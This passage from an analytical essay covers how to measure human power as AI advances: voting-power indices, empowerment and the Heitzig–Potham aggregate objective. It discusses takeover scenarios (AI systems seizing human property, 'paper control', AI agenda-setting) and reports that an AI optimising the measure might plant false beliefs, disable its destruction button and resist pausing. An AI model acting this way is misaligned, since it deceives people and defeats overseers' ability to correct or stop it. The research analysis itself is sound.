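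Deterrence may be more promising because it does not require people to be able to win. Suppose AI systems consider seizing humanity's 10 units in a contest with r = 1. They would succeed 99% of the time and gain 9.9 units on average. If they care only about resources, the attack is worthwhile only if they would lose less than 9.9 units, which is 1% of what they own. Humans could therefore protect themselves by being able to do about 10 units of damage, however rich the AI systems became. Bales similarly argues that if humans had weapons that would survive a first attack, the risk of retaliation might persuade even selfish AI systems to leave Earth to humans.

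The damage needed to deter AI systems from taking human property would rise if that property became more valuable to them. Duvenaud expects a long and comfortable period in which the machine economy grows and people enjoy their luxury apartments, with the danger coming later, when land or energy runs short. By then, an acre that supports a human family might be able to support millions of simulated minds, and the rest of society might regard the family as "criminally decadent". If humanity's land were worth 500 units to the AI systems, the threat of 10 units of damage would no longer deter them.

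Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people could keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, even when nobody needs their work. They compare this to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of labour but which people now have to maintain at the gym. Their example of destructive power is biological weapons, though they hope for something that would give people a say without endangering the world. The co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that such weapons would threaten people far more than they would threaten a state that runs on machines, and that they would give the state a reason to control its population more tightly or to want a smaller one.

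Beren (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad*, doubts that most people would notice much difference, because nearly everyone in history has had almost no influence over the wider world. But those people were usually protected by their rulers' dependence on their work. People in the shrinking share case would lack that protection, though they would be far richer.

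## Voting power and the power of a group to act

Voting power, unlike most other kinds of power a person has, can be measured exactly, because the rules fix the result of every possible combination of votes. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, published the first systematic measure of it in 1946, when many people hoped that the new United Nations would grow into a world government. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, describe how other researchers forgot his work and then reinvented it several times, the best known of them being John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, in 1965.

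The number of votes someone has is a poor guide to her power. From 1958 to 1972, Germany, France and Italy each had four votes in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union (EU), Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes, so Luxembourg's vote could change the outcome only if the other countries cast exactly 11 yes votes. That was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes, so Luxembourg had nominal control but no effective control.

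### Three measures

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is the probability that one voter could reverse the result by switching her vote, if everyone votes yes or no independently and at random. With n voters, the others can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ different patterns, all equally likely, so her power is:

ψ = (patterns in which her vote decides the result) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

How often a voter gets her way depends on luck as well as influence, so Penrose did not simply count that. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) point out in *A Priori Voting Power* that if countries had voted at random, even Luxembourg would have been on the winning side half the time.

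The sociologist James Coleman defined the "power of a collectivity to act" as a measure of the whole group. It is the share of the 2ⁿ possible patterns of yes-or-no votes by n members that pass a proposal.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a third measure in 1954. In their model, voters join the yes side one at a time, and the pivotal voter is the one who gives that side enough votes to win. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which she is pivotal, so the voters' indices add up to 1. Felsenthal and Machover interpret the index as a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide, such as government posts. Coleman objected that most votes only decide what the group will do, with no prize to divide. Researchers still use both indices. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) applies them to countries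 that may join the EU.

### Three voters under three rules

Under majority rule, each of three voters decides the result when the other two disagree. The other two disagree in two of their four possible voting patterns, so each voter's power is 1/2. Four of the eight patterns for all three voters contain at least two yes votes, so the group's power to act is also 1/2. If voters join the yes side one at a time, the second to join is pivotal. Each voter comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has an index of 1/3 by this measure.

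Under unanimity, a voter decides the result only when both of the others vote yes, which is one of the four ways those two can vote. Only one of the eight ways all three can vote passes a proposal. The last voter to join is pivotal, and each voter is last in a third of the possible orders, so the index is again 1/3.

Under a dictatorship, one voter decides the result in every pattern and the other voters never do. Proposals pass in the four patterns where the dictator votes yes.

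| Rule | Penrose–Banzhaf measure | Shapley–Shubik index | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Unanimity | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/8 |
| Dictatorship | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 |

The distribution of power within a group is therefore separate from the group's power to act. Changing from majority rule to dictatorship takes all power from two of the three voters but leaves the group just as able to act. Changing from majority rule to unanimity keeps the voters equal, but halves each one's power and cuts the group's power to act by three-quarters. The Shapley–Shubik index does not reflect the losses under unanimity. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) considers measuring concentration by summing the squares of the voters' indices, which gives 1/3 for both majority rule and unanimity, and 1 for dictatorship.

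Unanimity gives each of the three voters a veto. Coleman distinguished the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. Whenever a proposal passes, any voter could have stopped it, so each voter's power to prevent action is 1. When a proposal fails, a given voter could have rescued it in only one of the seven failing voting patterns, so her power to initiate action is 1/7.

Vetoes can almost paralyse a group. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, found that the rules of the UN Security Council nearly immobilised it from the start, and that enlarging it made this worse. If abstentions count as votes against, 57 of the 2,048 possible voting patterns (2.8%) passed a resolution in the original council of 11 members, compared with 2.6% in a council of 15. The real council can act more easily, because its permanent members can abstain without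 blocking a resolution. In *The voting power approach* (2003), Felsenthal and Machover used the same measure to predict that an EU council of 27 members would struggle to make decisions unless it lowered the number of votes required. But members can often overcome a low power to act by negotiating, and Coleman warned that his analysis alone could not predict how a group would behave.

A voter's absolute power can also rise while her relative power falls. Suppose the three voters who need unanimity admit a fourth but still require three yes votes. Each original member's power rises from 1/4 to 3/8, while her share of the members' combined power falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Like humans in the shrinking share case, she can do more than before but has a smaller share.

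### Eight billion voters

In a large electorate with an odd number of voters, majority rule makes one vote decisive only if all the others split exactly in half. To find the probability, we divide the number of ways to choose half of the other n − 1 voters by the total number of patterns:

ψ = C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ √(2/(πn))

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. The approximation gives about 8% for 101 voters and about 9 in a million for 8 billion. Because of the square root, each voter in an electorate 100 times as large has a tenth of the power.

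The group's power to act is 1/2 whether it has three members or 8 billion and one, so each member's tiny voting power does not show that humanity would be powerless. Individual voting power measures what one person can change while everyone else's vote stays the same, but a group can change many votes together. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine a country where 2,000,001 white voters always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters always vote against it. No single voter can change the result, but the white voters as a group always decide it.

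We can't find a group's power by adding up its members' voting power either. For 8 billion people the sum would be about 71,000, and a probability can't exceed 1. Penrose instead calculated the power of a bloc that always votes together while everyone else votes at random, conditions that no real election meets. By his method, a bloc of 200,000 people would decide about 97% of worldwide votes, because the random votes of the other 8 billion would nearly cancel out.

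### Whether people vote at random

In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the assumption that people vote randomly. If they did, percentage margins would shrink with the square root of the electorate, so a state with 100 times as many voters would typically have a tenth of the margin. They examined American presidential results by state from 1960 to 2000 and many other American and European elections, and found that margins hardly depended on the size of the electorate.

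The main reason is that voters change their minds together, for instance after a recession or a scandal. When Gelman and colleagues removed the national swings from the presidential results and shuffled congressional districts at random into imaginary states, the square-root pattern appeared almost perfectly. In the real data, the chance of casting a decisive vote was roughly proportional to 1/n (more precisely, 1/n^0.9).

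Suppose 8 billion people vote, and a forecast gives one side 52% of the vote with a standard error of three percentage points. The formula that Gelman and colleagues use puts one person's chance of deciding the result at about one in 750 million, which is several thousand times smaller than if everyone voted at random.

The Shapley–Shubik index also gives each voter 1/n under majority rule. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) relates it to the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, which treats every vote as the toss of a fair coin. The Shapley–Shubik index is equivalent to having everyone toss copies of the same biased coin, whose chance of landing on yes could be anything from 0 to 1. The shared bias acts like a national swing. Felsenthal and Machover object that this makes voters behave like clones, so the index no longer measures only the power that comes from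 the voting rule.

They defend random voting on the same grounds. They want to measure what a constitution grants each voter, so they deliberately ignore everything known about the voters' opinions. Equal voting power in this sense is like equality before the law, which does not guarantee equal success. They also argue that if we know nothing about 20 voters, we should treat every pattern of votes as equally likely. All 20 can vote yes in only one way, while exactly ten can do so in 184,756 ways, so an even split is far more probable than a unanimous yes.

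Gelman and colleagues reply that a rule can treat all voters alike without assuming that all voting patterns are equally likely, and that even a general rule should fit real elections on average. The dispute affects how votes should be allocated. Penrose wanted a nation of 400 million to have ten times as many votes in a world assembly as a nation of 4 million, but Gelman and colleagues' evidence suggests that the larger nation would need closer to 100 times as many for individual citizens to have equal power.

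Felsenthal and Machover have the better case when we compare rules for a small committee whose future members and business are unknown. But they also recommend assuming random voting to estimate actual power over the long run. The election data are evidence against this, because swings in opinion are a lasting feature of large electorates. *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) connects the two approaches. Its measure of bargaining power starts from voters' actual preferences, and averaging it over suitable sets of possible preferences gives values proportional to the Penrose–Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices.

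### Owner rule and paper control

If the thousand owners in the owner rule case decide by majority and vote at random, each has a Penrose–Banzhaf power of about 2.5%, nearly 3,000 times that of a voter in a worldwide election. Non-owners have no voting power. The owners' power to act as a group is about 1/2.

This would change if every owner had a veto. Only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible voting patterns would then pass a proposal, so the owners could almost never give the AI new instructions. The AI would still follow its old instructions perfectly, but changing them would require all thousand owners to agree.

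Paper control could arise in a similar way. If 8 billion people voted at random and a change to the AI systems needed a two-thirds majority, almost no change would pass, even though everyone had an equal vote. The effect of failing to act also depends on what happens by default. If a town council rejects a bridge, things stay as they were, but if an electorate fails to change the instructions of AI systems that run the economy, those systems keep making decisions under their existing instructions.

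The measures therefore detect paper control when the voting rule causes it, but not when a simple majority is enough to win and the AI systems ignore the result.

### Agenda control and carrying out decisions

Suppose three people vote by majority, and an AI system carries out their decision with probability q. Otherwise it does what it would have done anyway. Each voter's chance of changing what happens is then:

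effective power = q × ψ

Each voter's effective power is 1/2 when q = 1, 1/20 when q = 0.1, and 0 when q = 0. Her formal voting power and the group's formal power to act both stay at 1/2 whatever the value of q. Gelman and colleagues define a voter's power as the probability that party A wins if she supports it, minus the probability that A wins if she supports party B. This is Dahl's p₁ − p₂ applied to an election. To measure effective control, we have to apply the same subtraction to what the AI systems do, not to the announced result.

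An AI system that carried out every decision faithfully could still control the outcome by setting the agenda. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla must choose one of three policies:

- Ann prefers A to B, and B to C.
- Ben prefers B to C, and C to A.
- Carla prefers C to A, and A to B.

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the system wants A, it first holds a vote between B and C, which B wins. It then holds a vote between A and B, which A wins. It can get B or C instead by starting with a different pair, as long as people vote for the policy they prefer each time. Each voter has a voting power of 1/2 in every ballot, but the system chooses the policy. It could also leave an option, such as switching the system off, out of every ballot.

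Critics raised a similar objection about the EU, where the European Commission proposes laws and long negotiations often settle them before the Council votes. Felsenthal and Machover reply that researchers can combine several bodies into one composite decision rule. For example, if three people vote by majority and an AI system can veto the result, we can count the system as a fourth voter. Each person's power then falls to 1/4, the system's is 1/2, and the power to act falls to 1/4. If the system can impose decisions as well as block them, it is a dictator with a power of 1, and each person's power falls to 0.

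This reply works well for a veto that everyone knows about. But someone who relied on the written constitution would still calculate 1/2 for each person, and no rule records the influence an AI system has by drafting the options or filtering what voters read. That influence could begin long before anyone votes. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control of AI is meaningful only if it covers every decision point in developing and deploying a system. The paper matches these decisions with problems that voting theorists already study, such as electing several winners at once.

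Some people would go further and replace voting with an AI system that works out what the public wants. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) objects that voting, however crude, makes people's equality concrete and transparent in a way that AI tools cannot. Anyone can check how many ballots would have had to change to reverse an election, but it would be much harder to check how many people would have had to think differently for an AI system to reach another conclusion.

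### Contributing to a result

If five people vote unanimously under majority rule, none of them is decisive, because the proposal would still have passed if any one of them had voted against it. Yet together they brought about the result. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) therefore gives voters partial credit for contributing. In an example from Ingham and Kolodny, a vote for the winning side scores 1 if three of the five vote that way, 3/4 if four do and 3/5 if all five do.

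Abizadeh has used this idea of partial credit to argue that members of a lasting majority have more power than members of a lasting minority, since others regularly act with them. Ingham and Kolodny disagree, because one voter switching sides in their imaginary country would not change the result, whether that voter was white or black. A white voter's vote seems to matter more only if we assume that whatever changed his mind would have changed the other white voters' minds too.

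They compare this with a man named Jones who prays for rain on exactly those mornings when the forecast predicts it. Rain usually follows his prayers, and the days when he doesn't pray are usually dry. But he has no power over the weather, because on any given day it would have been the same whether he prayed or not.

Voters could be in Jones's position if AI advisers persuaded them to approve whatever the AI systems were about to do. Nearly everyone would be on the winning side, and the systems' actions would almost always match the vote. But the voters would have effective control only if a different vote would have changed what the systems did.

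## The power to reach goals, added up across people

Voting power doesn't cover the many things a person can do without a vote, such as change jobs, learn Portuguese or move in with her sister. To find out whether people in general are losing power-to in this wider sense, we would have to measure it for one person and then combine the figures for billions.

### Capabilities and information

The economist Amartya Sen developed the capability approach, the best-known account of power-to in this sense, in the 1980s. He came to it from development economics and social choice theory, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*. A person's capabilities are the things she is really able to do and to be. If two people own identical bicycles but one lives beside a motorway with no cycle path, only the other has the capability of cycling to work.

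LibreTexts' *A preliminary definition of the capability approach* describes the approach as a flexible framework rather than a precise theory. Anyone who applies it has to decide which capabilities matter. They also have to decide how to combine them into one overall assessment, even for a single person, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* points out. The approach therefore gives no figure for a society until someone has made these choices.

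Information theory offers a way to avoid listing capabilities. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed in 2005 to treat the link between an agent's actions and its later perceptions as a communication channel, and to measure how much information the channel can carry:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is what the agent's sensors register some steps later, and I(A; S) is the number of bits that S reveals about A. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. A person with four buttons that each reliably turn on a different light has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, but she has none if the lights come on at random whatever she presses. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because it keeps an option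 available.

This measure also counts worthless options. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three moves. In one version, an assistant gives her a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals. She can flip one switch or none at each move, so she has 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment, but she cannot reach any goal. In the other version, the switches are frozen and she can reach any goal, but her empowerment is only about 3.7 bits. An assistant that tried to maximise her empowerment would choose the first version.

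Klyubin and colleagues also defined empowerment for a single agent, based on what that agent can perceive, and gave no rule for combining the empowerment of several agents.

### Individual power in bits

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham published in August 2026, defines power in terms of people's ability to reach goals and includes a rule for combining that power across people. Its purpose is to give AI systems an objective they can pursue without knowing what anyone wants.

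In this scheme, a goal is a set of states of the world that someone might want to bring about. For each possible goal g, the AI system estimates C(g), the chance that the person would reach it if she tried. The estimate allows for her mistakes and for what other people are likely to do. It also discounts for delay, so at 1% per step, a goal she is certain to reach in ten steps scores 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

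Her individual power is then:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum is over all possible goals. If a person can choose between k goals and be sure of reaching whichever she picks, I is log₂ k, so a sure choice between two goals is worth 1 bit. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which rewards reliability, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, a person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes that she can each get half the time, has log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

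The measure uses a logarithm so that power in unrelated areas of life adds up. Someone who can choose any of eight dinners and any of four films has 3 bits of power over dinner and 2 bits over the film, which add up to 5 bits for the 32 possible evenings.

Another requirement is that all goals count alike, so the result depends heavily on which goals are listed. Suppose the list contains a thousand flavours of ice cream and one entry for removing the government. Someone who loses only the ability to remove the government goes from log₂ 1,001 to log₂ 1,000, a loss of about 0.001 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can be distorted in this way, by mistake or on purpose. They suggest making every state in the AI system's model of the world a possible goal, but then the result depends on how finely the model divides up each part of life. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot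 rewarded for increasing people's power could cheat by influencing which goals are on the list.

They also tested how closely the two measures agree when no options are worthless. In 1,000 random simulated environments with 50 situations each, the average rank correlation between empowerment and individual power was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings in every environment.

### From one person to many

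Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's individual power into an aggregate, P:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

This time the sum is over people, and ξ sets how strongly P falls with inequality. With ξ = 1, each person's term in the sum is 1 divided by the number of goals she can choose between. A person with few options therefore adds a lot to the sum, which lowers P.

If two people have 2 bits each, the sum is ¼ + ¼ = ½, so P = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has 0, the total number of bits is the same, but the sum is 1/16 + 1 and P is about −0.09.

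Heitzig and Potham did not simply pick this formula. They set out conditions that an aggregate should meet and proved that no other form meets them all. The main ones are:

- Anonymity: it does not matter which person has which amount of power.
- Independence: people whose power is the same in two situations do not affect which situation ranks higher.
- Delay: making every goal take longer, by the same factor for everyone, does not change the ranking.
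- Inequality aversion: moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, as long as the stronger one does not end up the weaker.
- Disempowerment focus: adding an all-powerful person changes nothing.

Anonymity and independence mean that P must depend on the sum of f(power) across people, with the same function f for everyone. A general delay takes an equal number of bits from everyone, and only three kinds of function keep the ranking unchanged when that happens: a straight line, which amounts to adding up bits; a growing exponential, which can amount to adding up options; and −2^(−ξI), which rises towards zero and levels off.

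Inequality aversion leaves only the last of these. But the rule about an all-powerful person excludes the other two by itself, because under either of them she would add an unlimited amount. Anyone who accepts that rule and the earlier ones must therefore accept inequality aversion too. The outer logarithm comes from a further condition, that one person's power in unrelated areas should still add up.

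The rule also has practical consequences in cases less extreme than the all-powerful person. Under owner rule, the thousand owners add almost nothing to the sum, so P depends almost entirely on the other eight billion people. Heitzig and Potham intended this because disempowerment is their main concern.

### Losses that gains to others cannot offset

Because −2^(−ξI) never rises above zero, anyone's gain can add only a limited amount to P. Heitzig and Potham prove that if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1, reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 lowers P whatever happens to k others who also started with 1 bit. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) set out an earlier version of the measure, which used ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options.

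With ξ = 1, however, the result protects her only when a single other person gains. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, so the sum is 1.5. If one of them drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, so P rises. An AI system guided by P could therefore take away one person's last choice to give two others more choices.

ξ would have to be about 33 to rule this out however many of the world's eight billion people benefit. But then P depends almost entirely on the least powerful person's power. If someone in a permanent coma has 0 bits, P stays very close to 0 as long as everyone else has at least 2 bits, and raising all the others from 2 bits to 20 would make almost no difference.

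Smaller losses are easier to offset. Heitzig and Potham calculate that, for ξ = 1, taking one option from a person who has 100 can be offset by giving two more to someone else who has 100, or five more to someone who has 200.

### Births, groups and power over others

P falls whenever another person with finite power joins the population. If n people have I bits each and ξ = 1, then:

P = I − log₂ n

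Each doubling of the population therefore lowers P by 1 bit, unless everyone's options double too. A world with one person who has a single choice between two goals (P = 1) ranks above a world with a thousand people who have 10 bits each (P ≈ 0.03).

Deaths are even harder to handle. Suppose three people have 2 bits each, which makes P about 0.42, and one of them dies. P rises to 1 if she is dropped from the sum, but falls to about −0.58 if she stays in it with 0 bits. An AI system that dropped the dead from the sum would have a reason to let people die. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise in very large settings, and leave open who counts as human, but this problem arises with only three people. Dividing the sum by the number of people would remove the penalty for births, but it would also break the rule that an all-powerful person adds nothing, since her arrival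 would improve the average.

The formula leaves out groups, because P depends only on individuals' figures. In Cohen's locked room, any one of ten prisoners can leave, but no two can. Suppose the AI system correctly predicts that no prisoner will go for the key. Each prisoner can then choose to leave or stay, so each has 1 bit, the same as if the door were open to everyone. In a footnote to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham suggest fixing this by giving every group a figure for the goals it could reach by acting together, but they do not develop the idea.

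They also leave for later research how much one person can affect what others are able to do. If a landlord could evict his tenant at any time but predictably won't, her measured power is about the same as if he couldn't.

### How an AI system guided by the measure would behave

The full proposal extends P over future times and uncertain outcomes, and has an AI system choose actions that tend to raise the result. Heitzig and Potham worked out what such a system would do in several simple situations.

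If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and does not mind a short wait, the system would ask once for confirmation before acting. It would also make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

The system would limit the number of options it offers, since people make mistakes when they have too many. The best number is roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best number is about 19, and she would pick the right option only 53% of the time. Whenever ζ = 2, the recommended menu is so long that she gets what she wants only about half the time, unless she can hardly choose at all. Someone who would rather have five options and nearly always get the right one might not feel empowered.

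Other results are more worrying. The system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach their goals, for instance by making them more willing to cooperate. It would also usually disable a button that destroys it, because losing its help would permanently reduce people's power.

The system would be more willing to let people pause it, unless it expected them to do so too often or they depended too heavily on its help. In one numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it, and the system leaves the pause button working if it expects to be paused in less than about one step in eleven. The proof behind this example appears to contain an error, because it raises power itself to an exponent, whereas P is defined using 2 raised to a multiple of power. Under that definition, with aversion to inequality between people and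 aversion to inequality between times both set to 1, the limit would be about one step in a thousand. If the system's help only doubled the person's options, the system would always accept being paused.

This measure is meant to prevent disempowerment, but it leads some way towards AI rule. It results in a system that nobody can destroy and that accepts a pause only when it estimates that people can manage without it for a while.

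So far there is little experimental evidence. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot to raise the power of a person stuck behind a locked door. In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way without knowing where she wanted to go. The simulation had only one person, so it could not test how the measure balances one person's power against another's. The 2026 paper announces a companion with empirical tests, which does not seem to have appeared as of early December 2026.

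### Other ways to add people up

There are simpler ways to combine individual figures, such as the total, the average, the level of the worst-off person, or the number of people above some threshold. To compare them on the four test cases, suppose that each of eight billion people has 10 bits today. These and the following numbers are invented:

- Under owner rule, a thousand owners have 40 bits each and everyone else has 6.
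- Under paper control, everyone still has about 10 bits.
- In the shrinking share case, everyone can reach ten times as many goals, which adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.
- Under AI rule, the AI systems look after people well, and each person has 12 bits to use in her own life.

| Case | Total (billion bits) | Average | Worst-off | People with at least 8 bits | P (ξ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
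| Today | 80 | 10 | 10 | 8 billion | −22.9 |
| Owner rule | 48 | 6 | 6 | 1,000 | −26.9 |
| Paper control | 80 | 10 | 10 | 8 billion | −22.9 |
| Shrinking share | 107 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 8 billion | −19.6 |
| AI rule | 96 | 12 | 12 | 8 billion | −20.9 |

All five methods rank owner rule last, but for the total and the average this depends on measuring power in bits. An owner with 40 bits can choose among about a trillion goals. If we add up goals instead of bits, the owners' gains far exceed everyone else's losses, and the total under owner rule is more than a hundred times today's.

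The worst-off person's level and the threshold count do not have this problem, since both depend only on who is above or below a given level. But both leave out a lot. If one person had 0 bits throughout, the worst-off level would be 0 in every row. The threshold count does not change when someone falls from 40 bits to 9, or from 7 to none.

Yang and colleagues simulated an assistant, its user and a bystander. They took 106 layouts in which an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander, and trained a new assistant to increase the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment, weighted equally. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference to it in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues note that there is no correct answer to whose power should come first.

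All five methods fail in the same way in the rows for paper control and AI rule. They score people under paper control the same as today, and people under AI rule higher, although in both cases humanity has lost most or all of its influence over civilisation. One person hardly ever has much of that influence to lose, as with a single vote in a worldwide election, and no way of adding up individual figures can give much weight to such a small loss.

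The result for AI rule also depends on which goals are on the list. If the list contained only goals for the future of civilisation, everyone would have 0 bits under AI rule, and no method would rank AI rule above owner rule.

### Inequality, groups and the power of AI systems

Anyone who wants a single number for human power has to decide how much inequality matters, which in the formula for P means choosing ξ. In a population of fixed size, a very small ξ ranks situations approximately by the average number of bits per person, and a very large ξ ranks them approximately by the number of bits the worst-off person has. Choosing ξ is a moral question, because it involves deciding how much power one person may lose for the sake of others.

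Anyone adding up power across people must also decide which groups to count. The simplest way to capture the disempowerment of humanity as a whole is to count humanity as one more agent with its own goals. If people acting together could choose either of two policies with certainty, humanity would have 1 bit of power, which it would lose if AI systems chose between the policies by coin toss. Including every group would be much harder. Even ten people form 1,023 groups, counting each person alone as one, and someone would have to decide whether a gain for a trade union or a nation can offset a loss for humanity.

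The last decision is how to treat power held by AI systems. P has no term for it, so the shrinking share case counts as pure improvement. A measure based on humanity's share of resources would fall from 100% to 1%. Heitzig and Potham describe how the gap between people and AI could widen unintentionally. A robot might do research and report everything it found, yet be the only one able to understand and use some of the results. They think it debatable whether this is a problem if human power is also growing.

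The power of AI systems can still affect P indirectly, through the estimates of what people can achieve. If there were a 10% chance that the systems would soon take everything people own, each person's chance of reaching most of her goals would fall by about a tenth. If the systems could take everything but certainly never would, her chance would not change. Two people who agreed on the formula and the list of goals could therefore reach different totals if only one of them trusted the AI systems.

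## Political equality and fair shares of influence

The entitlement baseline compares people's power with their fair share, most obviously an equal say. Philosophers disagree about what should be equal, and some think nobody has a basic claim to equal power.

### Impact and influence

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished political impact from influence in a 1987 article, "What Is Equality? Part 4", and summarised the distinction in a later lecture, *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution*. A person's impact is the difference she can make on her own by voting. Her influence also includes the difference she can make by leading other people to vote as she does. Two citizens with one vote each have equal impact, but one who owns a newspaper may have more influence.

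The other distinction is between horizontal equality, which is among citizens, and vertical equality, which is between citizens and officials. Dworkin thought that horizontal equality was not enough for democracy, because citizens of a totalitarian dictatorship are also equal in having no political power. Vertical equality of impact is impossible wherever people elect representatives, since a member of parliament votes on laws and her constituents do not. Vertical equality of influence is possible in principle, because if an official always voted as most of her constituents wished, her own opinion would count for no more than any of theirs.

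Paper control has perfect horizontal equality of impact. We can see what is wrong with it only if we extend the vertical comparison from officials to AI systems, which do much the same whatever people vote for.

Dworkin rejected equal influence as an ideal. He thought officials should sometimes lead opinion, especially on questions whose right answer does not depend on what people want. A vote is a good way to choose between a baseball stadium and an ice rink, because the better choice is the one more people would use. But majority support for capital punishment is not evidence that capital punishment is right. AI raises both kinds of question. How chatty an assistant should be is mostly a matter of taste, but whether it should be allowed to help a government track down protesters does not depend on what people want.

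Dworkin's example of unequal influence among citizens was a Rockefeller whose wealth gives him far more influence than other people. One could object to the unequal influence itself, or only to the unjust distribution of wealth behind it. To separate these objections, Dworkin imagined a society with a fair distribution of wealth, in which some people still had more influence because they had studied harder, campaigned more or earned others' trust. He saw nothing wrong with this inequality. If people held back for fear of exceeding their share of influence, he wrote, campaigning would become "a pointless minuet of deference".

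In *Why Egalitarian Distributive Justice Needs Equal Suffrage*, Li (2022) explains that Dworkin later defended equal votes mainly as a symbol of everyone's equal standing in societies like ours. On this view, a society that attached no such meaning to votes would not need them to be equal. Li objects that voting differs from a custom such as wearing black at funerals, where another colour could express the same respect, because changing how many votes each person has changes which laws the state enforces. Paper control supports Li's objection, because under it votes could keep all their symbolic meaning and people would still have lost something important.

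### Equal influence, or an equal chance of it

Thomas Christiano's argument for an equal say starts from people's disagreement about how to organise the society they share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, he holds that everyone's interests matter equally, that people understand one another's interests poorly and with bias, and that each person has an interest in being able to see that others treat her as an equal. People can check that everyone has an equal say, but they could not easily check that a few wise rulers were acting in everyone's interest, even if they were.

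One objection is that equal power may be an incoherent goal in a modern state, which needs representatives and experts. Another is that a minority has little reason to feel treated as an equal if it loses every vote.

John Rawls proposed a less demanding standard, which he called the fair value of the political liberties. Citizens with similar talent and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy and holding office, whatever their wealth or class. People may therefore have more influence than their neighbours because they are gifted campaigners, but not because they are rich. Dworkin, however, objected to limits on campaign spending because they stop people who care about politics from spending their fair share of wealth on what matters most to them.

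Equal chances of influence can still be tiny. If a yearly lottery filled the thousand owners' places, rich and poor would have the same chance of directing AI, but that chance would be less than one in five million each year.

In *Rule Over None* (2014), Niko Kolodny defends equal influence as part of a society in which nobody is anyone else's inferior. Political power matters especially because it includes the power to use force, which usually determines who holds other kinds of power. Kolodny (2023) applies the same concern about inferiority to corruption, paternalism and the rule of law.

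Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, replies with an example based on Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century. A stable Protestant majority passes laws that subordinate Catholics, although every Catholic can vote and speak freely. In this case equal votes do not prevent a rigid hierarchy, and a dictator who cared about equality might do better. Sharp (2024), in *What’s Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, raises a more basic doubt about whether Kolodny has adequately explained why hierarchies are objectionable in themselves.

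Arneson also points out that Kolodny's ideal requires equal influence but not positive influence. If a random process made all political decisions and no citizen could control it, everyone would have zero influence, and this would not violate the ideal.

### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. A person's stake is the difference the decision makes to her interests, which include everything that helps her life go well. Feeling strongly about the decision does not by itself increase her stake.

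Their best argument is that equal power can leave everyone with little control over their own lives. If a whole nation voted on each village's affairs, it would treat all villages equally, but each would live under rules made mostly by outsiders. Giving each village control of its own affairs shows greater respect to all of them. The principle also explains individual rights, since nobody else has a comparable stake in what a person thinks or whether someone beats her.

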